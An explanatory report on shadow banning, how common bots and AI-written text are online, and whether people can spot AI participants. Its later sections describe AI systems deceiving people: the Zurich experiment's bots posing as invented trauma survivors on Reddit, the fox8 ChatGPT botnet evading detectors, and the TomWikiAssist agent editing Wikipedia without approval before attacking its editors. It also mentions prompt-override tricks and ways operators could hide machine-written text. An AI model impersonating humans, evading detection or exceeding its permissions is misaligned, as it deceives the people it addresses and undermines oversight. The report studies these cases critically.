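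Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm systematically penalises links. This is plausible, since a platform earns more when people stay on it, but they compared tweets by different people. News organisations and automated accounts post many links, and their followers may pay less attention than an ordinary person's friends do. A better test would compare each account's tweets that have links with its tweets that don't. Even if the penalty is real, a rule that ranks every post with a link lower is quite different from a label on a particular user. It counts as a shadow ban only in the broad sense, and only if the platform keeps it secret.

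*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. In April 2026, the researchers recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: American immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When they treated each of their 556,946 hourly readings as separate evidence, as a naive analysis would, the sides appeared to differ enormously in reach. On Israel and Palestine, the calculated probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10<sup>146</sup>.

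But a video's views at three o'clock are almost the same as its views at two o'clock, and one popular account can contribute dozens of videos. When Ibrahim and Girmay gave each account a single value, the gap was no longer significant. They measured it with Cliff's delta, which pairs accounts from opposite sides and takes the share of pairings in which one side's account has the greater reach, minus the share in which the other side's does. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every account on one side has greater reach than every account on the other. The result was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, both well within the range expected by chance. They also assigned accounts to sides at random, so any difference had to be accidental. The naive analysis, which treated each view count as independent, still reported a significant gap 95 per cent of the time, while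 the account-level analysis did so about 4 per cent of the time, as it should.

The remaining differences had ordinary explanations. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and typically had 3.6 times as many followers. Views rise more slowly than follower numbers, so measuring views per follower makes big accounts look suppressed. The same problem could explain part of the link penalty on X, if accounts that post links tend to have more followers. Videos critical of Trump or supportive of Palestine drew more likes, shares and saves per view, so their creators may have had good reason to think the videos were popular and to wonder why more people weren't seeing them.

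Ibrahim and Girmay say they can rule out moderate-to-large suppression, but their data seem too limited to support that. Only 31 accounts posted about Trump and 25 about Israel and Palestine, and the margin of error allows a Cliff's delta of about 0.5. One side could therefore have greater reach in three out of four pairings without the researchers detecting it. They also compared only the two sides, so they couldn't have detected TikTok suppressing both equally or singling out a few creators.

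### Planting posts on Instagram

An investigator who creates the accounts and chooses what they post can avoid some of these problems. For *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), reporters at The Markup, an American news site, opened 70 accounts and invented a hashtag, #markuptest. They first posted everyday photos, such as pets and plants, and 148 of 152 appeared on the hashtag's page at least once. They then posted pictures of tanks, soldiers and bombed buildings, mostly from the Israel–Hamas war and without blood or casualties. Only 9 of the 29 war pictures ever appeared, compared with 158 of 172 other photos, so war pictures were 8.5 times as likely to stay hidden.

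Ten accounts also posted comments that looked like spam. Eight of these comments stayed visible to the accounts that posted them but never appeared to any other logged-in account, and Instagram sent no notice. This is close to a shadow ban in the narrow sense, but limited to single comments. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* describes a patent of Instagram's parent company, Meta, filed in 2011, for showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author wouldn't realise it was blocked. A company spokesperson said that Meta's patents don't necessarily cover the technology it uses.

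The reporters found no evidence that Instagram hid an account's later posts because it had supported one side in the war, broken the rules before or used a banned hashtag. In the test of earlier rule-breaking, 20 accounts posted spam and insults. Two days later, only 24 of their 37 ordinary photos were visible, but so were only 54 of 77 photos from accounts outside that experiment, a similar share. Almost all the missing photos from the offending accounts appeared later. Without the other accounts for comparison, the reporters might have wrongly reported a penalty.

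The sample was small. The accounts were new, and they shared devices and internet addresses, so Instagram may have treated them with more suspicion than established accounts. A hashtag page is also only one of the places where people see photos. Meta admitted that it makes mistakes but denied that it deliberately and systematically suppresses any particular voice.

### How users investigate

Users usually start by checking their own engagement figures. Ibrahim and Girmay note that, among people in the CDT survey who believed they had been shadow-banned, 44 per cent pointed to falling engagement and 42 per cent had looked for their posts from a second account. Respondents could choose up to two answers. Friends may also tell users that their posts have stopped appearing.

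Marketplace's *On Instagram, politics is the new taboo* (2024) describes how Arielle Fodor, a former kindergarten teacher, came to suspect a shadow ban. She had more than 370,000 followers on Instagram, where she gently told off misbehaving adults as "Mrs. Frazzled". Her videos sometimes got millions of views, but this didn't seem to happen when she talked about the election. After a columnist investigated, the *Washington Post* found that Instagram was giving some election-related content lower priority. The finding makes her suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't prove that Instagram limited the reach of any particular video, because people who followed her for comedy may have skipped the politics.

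The Reynolds Journalism Institute advises users to watch for sudden drops in reach and to compare their posts with similar ones from accounts that get comparable engagement. The comparison helps because view counts vary widely on their own. When The Markup charted the views of short videos from several people who said they had been shadow-banned, it found wild swings but no clear pattern of suppression. A post that follows an unusually popular one is likely to do worse even if the platform does nothing to suppress it.

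Checking tools can spare users some of this work. For X, the Reynolds Journalism Institute mentions the browser extension Shadowban Scanner and HiSubway's Twitter Shadowban Test. Le Merrer's team took its methods from an earlier site of this kind, so these tools probably share the main limitation of the team's study, which is that a clean result rules out only the restrictions tested for.

On Instagram's Account Status page, holders of business and creator accounts can see whether Instagram may recommend their accounts to non-followers. The page is convenient, but Instagram decides what it displays, so it isn't an outside check. The Markup's *What to Do If You Think You've Been Shadowbanned on Instagram* (2024) found that users can't always see on the page what Instagram has done to their posts.

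Some users investigate together. Oliver Haimson and his colleagues at the University of Michigan surveyed and interviewed social media users of different races, genders and sexual orientations, and found that they tested each other's suspicions and reported back, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". Members of a group can look for each other's posts and check whether several of them lost reach on the same day.

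Such a group needs members who post about other things. In October 2023, Instagram users who had begun posting about the war in Gaza noticed that fewer people were seeing their Stories. Meta told The Markup that the cause was a bug, since fixed, that had affected users around the world regardless of what they posted about. If so, a group made up only of people posting about Gaza would have seen every member's views fall and blamed the subject. A few members who posted about cooking could have shown whether the fall was more general.

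### What a drop in engagement proves

The value of a clue depends on how often it also appears when there is no ban. Suppose a platform has restricted one user in 40, roughly the rate Le Merrer's team found on Twitter. Suppose also that engagement falls noticeably for 90 per cent of restricted users and 20 per cent of everyone else, and that a post is missing from a logged-out view for 95 per cent of restricted users and, because of a glitch, 1 per cent of the others. The four percentages are invented for the example. With 40,000 users, these assumptions give the following numbers.

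| Users | Restricted | Not restricted | Chance of a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 39,000 | 2.5% |
| Engagement has fallen | 900 | 7,800 | 10% |
| Engagement has fallen and the post is missing when logged out | 855 | 78 | 92% |

A drop in engagement makes a shadow ban four times as likely, but nine out of ten users who see a drop haven't been banned, because the fifth of unbanned users who see one far outnumber all banned users. A post missing from the logged-out view is much stronger evidence, since posts rarely go missing for other reasons. For a user who knows nothing about their engagement, a missing post would raise the chance of a ban from 2.5 to 71 per cent.

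The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether the user is restricted. A technical fault could break this assumption by both cutting engagement and hiding the post. If the post were missing for 10 per cent of the unrestricted users whose engagement had fallen, instead of 1 per cent, the final figure would be only 52 per cent. Checking again a few days later would help, because a temporary fault may have cleared by then.

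If the post does appear, the chance of a restriction in this example falls below 1 per cent, but only if the check would have revealed the restriction. The Markup's reporters could read the hidden spam comments on Instagram in a logged-out browser, although no logged-in user except the author could see them. A logged-out check alone would have missed that restriction, so it helps to have a friend check from their own account as well. Neither check can detect demotion in the feed, because a demoted post still appears on its author's profile.

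## How much of a feed comes from bots, and who puts them there?

A friend with a second account can confirm that a post is visible, but not that the accounts replying to it belong to people. Estimates of how much online activity is automated range from under 5 per cent to more than half. They differ partly because they measure different things and partly because bot-detection programs make mistakes.

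### Accounts, posts, views and traffic

Suppose 5 per cent of a platform's accounts are bots and each bot posts ten times as often as a person. Out of 100 accounts, the 5 bots write 50 posts in the time the 95 people take to write 95, so bots write 50 of every 145 posts, or about 34 per cent. In general, if a share p of accounts are bots and each posts k times as often as a person, their share of posts is

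pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If bots write a third of the posts on a platform, and each bot post gets a tenth as many views as a person's post, bots receive about 5 per cent of all views. A critic could cite the first figure and the company the last, and both would be telling the truth.

In studies of Twitter, suspected bots mostly posted only somewhat more than other accounts. In *Social Bots’ Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter*, 8.87 per cent of accounts looked like bots and wrote 11 per cent of the tweets, about 1.3 times as many each as the other accounts. In one of the discussions in *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023), bots made up 28.9 per cent of accounts and wrote 37.1 per cent of tweets, about 1.5 times as many each. Pew Research Center (2018) found a larger share for links, with suspected bots posting 66 per cent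 of the tweeted links to popular websites. Just 500 very active accounts posted 22 per cent of the links to prominent news sites.

The highest figures are for web traffic. The security firm Imperva attributed 49.6 per cent of traffic in 2023 to automated programs. But traffic means requests to servers, so it includes search engines indexing pages and programs copying text to train language models. Most automated programs never post anything, so the traffic figure is almost no help in estimating how much of a feed comes from bots.

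Platforms usually report what share of their accounts are fake. Before Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 per cent of the daily users it could show advertisements to. Its staff reviewed random samples of accounts and could use private information, such as phone numbers and internet addresses. Outside researchers never see that information, so nobody outside the company could repeat the check. The company also had a reason to prefer a low number, since advertisers pay to reach people.

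Facebook has estimated that roughly 3 to 5 per cent of its monthly users are fake accounts, yet it removed about 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, when it had about 2.4 billion users. These figures can both be right if, as Facebook said, it caught most of the accounts within minutes of registration, before they could appear in anyone's feed. The number of removals measures how often people try to create fake accounts, and may rise simply because the filters improve.

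### The 20 per cent estimate

The best-known academic estimate comes from *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025), which found that an average of 20 per cent of the accounts in a discussion were bots, rising to 43 per cent for the 2020 American election. Ng and Carley combined Twitter data from 2018 to 2021 on seven events, including elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. The data covered about 200 million users and 5 billion tweets. A machine-learning program called BotHunter scored each account, and the researchers counted those scoring above 0.70 as bots.

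Ng and Carley say bots make up 20 per cent of the "chatter", but they measured the share of accounts, not tweets. They count any automated account as a bot, including one that posted public health updates, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many accounts were pretending to be people.

Ordinary users also dealt with fewer bots than the headline figure of 20 per cent suggests. The study looked at whom each account had replied to, quoted, mentioned or retweeted, and who had done the same to it. Only about 7 per cent of people's contacts, counted this way, were bots. Bots mostly retweeted, while people were more likely to reply. The 7 per cent figure is therefore more relevant than the 20 per cent figure to someone wondering who is answering them.

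BotHunter also classified about 20 per cent of accounts as bots in data from 2023 to 2025. Ng and Carley take this as a sign that it still works on newer bots, but it could equally mean that BotHunter scores about a fifth of almost any population above its threshold. When Ng and Carley had three small language models write 60 tweets about the coronavirus, the average score was 0.69, just below the threshold, so BotHunter would classify many bots that write this way as human.

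### Why critics distrust bot classifiers

Most of the criticism has concerned Botometer, an Indiana University tool that many studies of Twitter relied on. It was trained on accounts that people had labelled as human or automated, and it scores an account using more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and contacts. Researchers have chosen different score thresholds for calling an account a bot. The vaccine study used 0.5. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* used 0.65 on a related Botometer score, added the results of its own models, and classified nearly half of 93,499 accounts as bots.

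Bot-detection tools can also give different results for the same discussion. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, an analysis with tweetbotornot reported widespread bot-like behavior under a hashtag that blamed arsonists. *#ArsonEmergency and Australia's "Black Summer"* (2020) checked 927 accounts from the early phase of the same discussion with Botometer, which rated only 9 as bots.

Even a fairly accurate classifier exaggerates when bots are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of accounts are bots, and the program catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of people. Out of 100 accounts it flags 4 bots and 9.5 people, so a researcher who simply reports the result will announce 13.5 per cent, and seven in ten of the supposed bots will be human. If the error rates are known, the researcher can recover the true share by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing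 by the difference between the two rates:

(13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5 per cent

The error rates change with the language, the subject and the year. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer in 2020 and found it was less precise outside English and that its scores drifted over time, so the same account could count as a bot one month and a person another. A correction based on English accounts from 2018 may be badly wrong for German accounts from 2020.

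### The fox8 botnet

ChatGPT caused the opposite problem, in which classifiers missed bots. ChatGPT often included the phrase "as an AI language model" when it refused a request. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for this phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people quoting the chatbot. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, and a search for accounts that linked to any of the three found 1,140.

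These accounts formed a simulated crowd that promoted cryptocurrency accounts and the three websites, which copied articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The accounts posted selfies stolen from other sites, and most had profiles that mentioned cryptocurrency. Many were more than seven years old. Each followed about 13 of the others, and any two were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of users who had discussed AI.

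The operator apparently published whatever ChatGPT returned, including refusals. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets that exposed the accounts in this way. About 81 per cent followed requests for harmful or hateful material, and another 12 per cent followed requests ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as opening a tweet to answer it. Harmless requests seldom produce a refusal, so the 81 per cent figure doesn't mean that most of the botnet's tweets were abusive.

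Botometer rated nearly all 1,140 accounts as human. It was trained before ChatGPT existed, and these accounts mixed original tweets, replies and retweets much as people do. Programs that detect machine-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's own detector flagged the refusals, but its scores for the other tweets ranged across the whole scale.

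Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account looked more promising. On a test set with equal numbers of fox8 bots and people, the method reached an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean it caught every bot and flagged nobody else. Yang and Menczer then tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the rest had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

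The accounts were much easier to recognise as a group, because they shared links and followed each other. Spotting the group requires data on many accounts at once, which an ordinary user doesn't have, and Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023. The discovery also depended on the operator being careless, since a filter that deleted any tweet containing the telltale phrase would have kept these accounts out of the search.

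### The Chinese accounts that X reported

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 200 of them had posted about American data centres, arguing that the centres raised household electricity bills and strained the grid. X acknowledged that this was a legitimate debate and said it had suspended accounts that broke its rules. It did not explain how it had linked the accounts to China or what the rest of them were doing. Nobody outside X has confirmed the figure of 200,000.

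Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts, and found 90 posts, all from January. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts and that none had received any engagement, probably because X had suspended them so quickly. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, whereas X's announcement about them had 3.2 million views.

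Linvill's search could find only accounts that used that hashtag, so some of the other 140 or so may have reached more people. But the case shows that a large number of accounts may have little effect on anyone's feed. The accounts that posted about data centres made up a thousandth of the farm, and those Linvill traced had no measurable audience. OpenAI had described a similar effort in June, when it banned a group of probably Chinese users who had asked ChatGPT for posts criticising American data centres.

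### How much of the text comes from language models

The newest measurements are of text instead of accounts. They come from two companies that sell AI detectors and offer browser extensions that check posts as people scroll past them. GPTZero's extension flagged 18 per cent of posts on five platforms as AI-written between July and October 2026; the share was 25 per cent on Facebook and about 5 per cent on YouTube (Cui, 2026, *Scrolling through ghosts*). Pangram's average was 13.8 per cent, based on about a million posts from users who had agreed to share their results (Spero, 2026, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*). The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* lists Pangram's figures by post length, and the two companies' results broadly agree on the three platforms that both report.

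| Platform | GPTZero, all posts | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 3% | 13% |

The averages depend heavily on what the extension's users read. LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts Pangram checked and 62 per cent of those it flagged, so a group that used LinkedIn less would have produced a much lower average. People who install an AI detector may also have unusual feeds. Pangram skips anything under 50 words, which excludes most everyday replies, and it counts each post once however many people saw it. Both companies benefit commercially from alarming results, and GPTZero's detector is a later version of the one that missed the fox8 tweets.

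A more important limitation is that AI-written text doesn't have to come from a bot. LinkedIn has a button for improving a post with AI, and a person who uses it can still read the replies. Conversely, a bot that only retweets people publishes no AI-written text. On Reddit, where most users are anonymous and bots would be easiest to hide, Pangram judged 98.1 per cent of the replies it scanned to be human-written. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) also found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in communities where people ask for information than in others, although it did not estimate how common such comments were overall.

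Estimates for the wider web vary even more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 onwards and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. To measure false alarms, they used pages from before 2022, when almost nothing was AI-written. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 per cent on the most connected, such as the Internet Archive.

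Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI on only 9.35 per cent of English-language .com pages in early 2026. The later date of the other estimate explains little of the gap, since the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. Restricting the sample to English .com pages should have raised Pew's figure, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text more common on English pages and on .com pages. Pew's figure is probably lower mainly because it counts the pages its detector flagged, without adjusting for those it missed.

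Pew Research Center also compared two versions of the Pangram detector and found that they agreed on 96 per cent of pages. Most pages are human-written, so the two would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61. If both versions flagged about the same number of pages, they agreed on fewer than half of the pages that either one flagged. A verdict on a single page therefore deserves little trust, but the estimated share of AI-written pages can still be roughly right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

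A third figure counts only new articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that the share of news articles, blog posts and listicles written mainly by AI has stayed near 50 per cent for more than a year. This share can be higher than the quarter reported for the web as a whole because many older pages are still online.

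### Bots that platforms run themselves

Platforms also have reasons to add fake participants, especially when a site is new and empty. When Reddit opened in 2005, its founders posted links under many invented names. Steve Huffman, one of the founders, later explained that their submission page had an extra box for a username, and that the site created a new account for whatever name they typed. The founders chose the links themselves, but visitors were not told that so few people were posting them. The fake accounts made the site look busy and gave the founders early influence over what people would post there. After a few months, Reddit had enough real users for the founders to stop.

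Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs, made money directly from fake people. Men could join for free but had to pay to send messages, and many of the women who seemed interested in them did not exist. The journalist Annalee Newitz analysed data that hackers leaked in 2015 and counted about 70,000 female bots. Staff called the fake women "angels", the name that Near's mock article later gave to Reddit's imaginary flatterers. For a time the site admitted in its terms of service that some profiles were fictitious, but a man reading a message could not tell whether it came from one of them.

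In December 2016, the company agreed to pay about $1.6 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states over its fake profiles and poor data security. The FTC said the site had used fake profiles until August 2014 to get free users to pay. This is perhaps the closest that any known case run by a platform comes to heaven banning, since the operator invented people who flattered a particular user. But the site did not cut the men off from everyone else, and it used the flattery to sell them messages.

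Online game companies add bots to fill matches and to give beginners someone to beat. Epic Games announced in 2019 that it was adding bots to Fortnite and that players would meet fewer as they improved, but it did not label them. Epic benefits because new players who win occasionally are less likely to give up. Hidden bots matter more when players bet on the result. A 2023 lawsuit accused AviaGames, which runs cash tournaments on phones, of telling customers they were playing people of similar skill while matching them with bots, which would let the company keep the stakes, but AviaGames denied it.

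In 2023, Meta openly created AI characters with their own Instagram and Facebook profiles, labelled as managed by Meta, in the hope of increasing engagement. They attracted little attention until around the new year of 2025, when a Meta executive said he expected AIs to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". Users then found the old profiles and mocked them, and Meta deleted them after mostly bad publicity. SocialAI also told its users that the other participants were AI, but it attracted people who wanted that.

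Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026, was billed as a place where AI agents post and humans are welcome to watch. It mostly misled people who took that description literally. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that humans could post while posing as agents, the reverse of the usual deception in which bots pose as humans. The operator gained enormous publicity, and Meta bought the site in March.

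Moltbook was lively but repetitive. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that the typical post had 4 comments, while posts in the general section averaged 56.7. Sections about cryptocurrency and trading also drew many comments, largely because of spam and self-promotion. Most posts got their first comment almost immediately, so agents like these could easily supply the replies that a shadow-banned user would otherwise not get.

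### The dead internet theory

The dead internet theory holds that bots and automated content have largely replaced people online. It spread from a 2021 post on a small forum, whose author also claimed that the American government was using AI to deceive the whole population. Many people now use the phrase only for the first claim, and the evidence for the two claims is very different.

The first claim is partly right. Automated programs make about half of all web requests, and language models write about half of new articles and nearly as large a share of long LinkedIn posts. Bots can also overwhelm a particular site. Digg, an old rival of Reddit, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later, blaming an "unprecedented bot problem". But about three-quarters of web pages show no AI writing after correction for errors, and most posts on every social platform measured show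 none either. Much of the AI text there probably comes from people using a writing tool.

The theory's timing is also wrong for AI-written text. Its early supporters thought the internet had died around 2016, but Visokay and colleagues found almost no AI-written pages before 2022. Older kinds of bots were common by then, as Pew's study of links shows, but they mostly repeated what people had written.

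Nothing in these cases supports the second claim. The operators had separate and often petty aims, such as advertising cryptocurrency or selling messages to lonely men. If X is right about the Chinese accounts, a foreign group tried to influence Americans, but the attempts Linvill could trace reached nobody. The fox8 case shows that detectors miss capable bots, so every estimate could be too low. A believer could argue that a competent conspiracy would use such bots, but that isn't evidence for any particular higher number or for a common organiser.

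An individual may also meet many bots in one place even where bots are rare on average. Yang and Menczer found that fox8 accounts filled the replies, retweets and likes of one account they were promoting. Somebody who opened that page would have seen a crowd made up almost entirely of bots, though Yang and Menczer believed such bots were still rare on the platform. By contrast, if 7 per cent of a person's contacts were bots and each reply came from a random contact, the chance that five replies in a row all came from bots would be about two in a million.

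## Can people tell when the others are not human?

In short written conversations, people often can't tell a language model from a person if the model has been told to play a suitable character. Researchers know much less about groups. A user surrounded by bots could compare them with each other, but studies have rarely tested whether people do this.

### One-to-one conversation

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes to question both partners. The researchers measured how often interrogators mistook the machine for the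 person, which would happen half the time if they were guessing. The researchers later ran a 15-minute version with 205 people.

| Machine | Instructions | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Play a character | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play a character | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 38% | not tested |
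| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | not tested |

The basic instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it recent news. The fuller version also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, which doubled GPT-4.5's score. Interrogators then picked it as the human over a real person nearly three times in four. They weren't guessing, since something about it struck them as more human than the people were. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of a person, which a machine can sometimes match better than a person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

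Giving interrogators three times as long didn't help them. Knowing the same places as the person they were questioning might help, because the students, who could ask each other about lunch spots on campus, did better than the online participants. But the students also did better with almost every other kind of question, so they may just have been better interrogators.

Many earlier tests gave the interrogator only one partner, who might be a person or a machine. This is closer to meeting a stranger online, where there is no known human to compare with. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a version in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent of games against a bot. The newest model in any of these results, GPT-5, is more than a year old, and people would probably find current models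 harder to identify.

### Naming the bots in a discussion

*AI Among Us*, a University of Notre Dame study, had people and bots discuss politics on a private copy of the social network Mastodon. The study ran for three rounds of four days each, after which the human participants had to say which accounts were bots. They were wrong 58 per cent of the time, although they knew that bots were present.

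*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 36 people each had to play a character, from a description written in the same way as the instructions for the 30 bots. This made the task harder, because participants had to tell bots from people who were also acting.

In a follow-up survey, Radivojevic and colleagues showed 1,095 people the opening replies from two of these discussions and asked them to mark the ones written by bots. Accuracy was again 42 per cent, lower than tossing a coin would give. Bots had written 85 per cent of the responses in the original experiment, so if the survey had a similar mix, anyone who marked every reply as a bot would have scored about 85 per cent. The low score therefore partly reflects an assumption that most participants were human, which is reasonable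 on most platforms but would be badly wrong in a simulated community.

Hardly anyone showed much skill, however. Each discussion had five replies to judge, and 54 participants got all five right in one of the two discussions, while two did so in both. Coin tosses would have produced about 66 and 1. Participants did feel less comfortable reading posts they believed came from bots, but this could be a reaction to the belief rather than to the text itself.

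### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit with 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The team used dozens of bots, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*, and posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder.

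*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary write-up, describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the post. The second also used a language model's guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case, the system produced 16 drafts and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen comment for harmful content, and it was posted after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

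Many comments relied on invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Readers would naturally give such testimony more weight than an abstract argument.

The write-up reports that 18 per cent of the personalised comments and 17 per cent of the generic ones earned a delta, compared with 3 per cent of human comments. The rate for the model trained on successful comments was 9 per cent. Guessing the author's background therefore made little measurable difference. The comparison with humans is less certain, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 after excluding those later deleted. Post authors who changed their minds may have been more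 likely to leave their posts up.

The write-up also says that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The moderators' account fits this, since they learned of the experiment from the researchers. However, the claim about users comes only from the team, which could have seen public replies but not private doubts or reports to moderators. The subreddit's strict civility rules may also have discouraged people from calling a stranger a bot.

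The moderators told the community about the experiment in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the dispute that followed. The researchers apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling users would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators said they had helped with other studies, and they objected to researchers manipulating members without asking. The need for secrecy doesn't fully answer this objection, because the team could have asked the moderators without alerting ordinary users, though the moderators would probably have refused.

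The university had approved the study. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress. Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action. According to 404 Media, the university said the results would not be published and it was investigating how the team had conducted the research.

### How Wikipedia's editors caught an agent

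In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors caught an AI participant much sooner. An account called TomWikiAssist had begun editing in the first week of the month, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). It belonged to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the company Covexent, ran the agent, which chose subjects, researched them and wrote new articles.

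Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* says an AI agent edited Wikipedia for weeks before anyone noticed. But Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the I'm being censored playbook* says editors identified it in early March, which means it went unnoticed for only days. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports that its articles looked machine-written, and its username strongly suggested an assistant. When editors questioned it, it admitted that it was an AI. An editor then blocked it indefinitely because Wikipedia requires approval for bots and it had none.

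The agent later published blog posts complaining about the editors, though Jacobs said he might have suggested the subject. On 20 March, the English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models, with limited exceptions for copy-editing and translation.

The Zurich accounts claimed to be people with painful personal histories, while TomWikiAssist told the truth when asked. Wikipedia's editors also had a reason to ask, because they check each other's work and unapproved bots are against the rules even if their articles are good. Readers of a persuasive comment on r/changemyview have no similar reason to investigate. The Wikipedia case doesn't show that the editors would have caught an agent instructed to lie, and any agents they missed would not have made the news.

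### Which clues work

Direct questions reveal little when an operator has prepared for them. Interrogators asked their partners whether they were human in 19 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games, and small talk was the most common approach. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models' training data contain so many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, but few did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. One Wikipedia editor tried a similar trick on TomWikiAssist with a trigger meant to make Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue, but it failed.

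Readers who can't ask questions often rely on unreliable features to judge whether a writer is human. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), participants judging written self-descriptions tended to see first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, but both were equally common in the AI-written texts. An operator who knows this can add more of them, and Jakesch and colleagues showed that AI systems could produce text that people rated as human more often than real human writing.

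Better clues do exist. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. People did much worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. When asked to pick the human answer, they were right only about 55 to 58 per cent of the time, an estimate based on the study's sensitivity score. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

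The clues differed between the two models. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers noticed. GPT-5's were closer to human length but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, and readers made little use of either clue. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same task, it used both clues well and easily outperformed the readers. Learning the signs of one model's writing may therefore not help much with the next, and an operator could remove these clues by adding a few mistakes.

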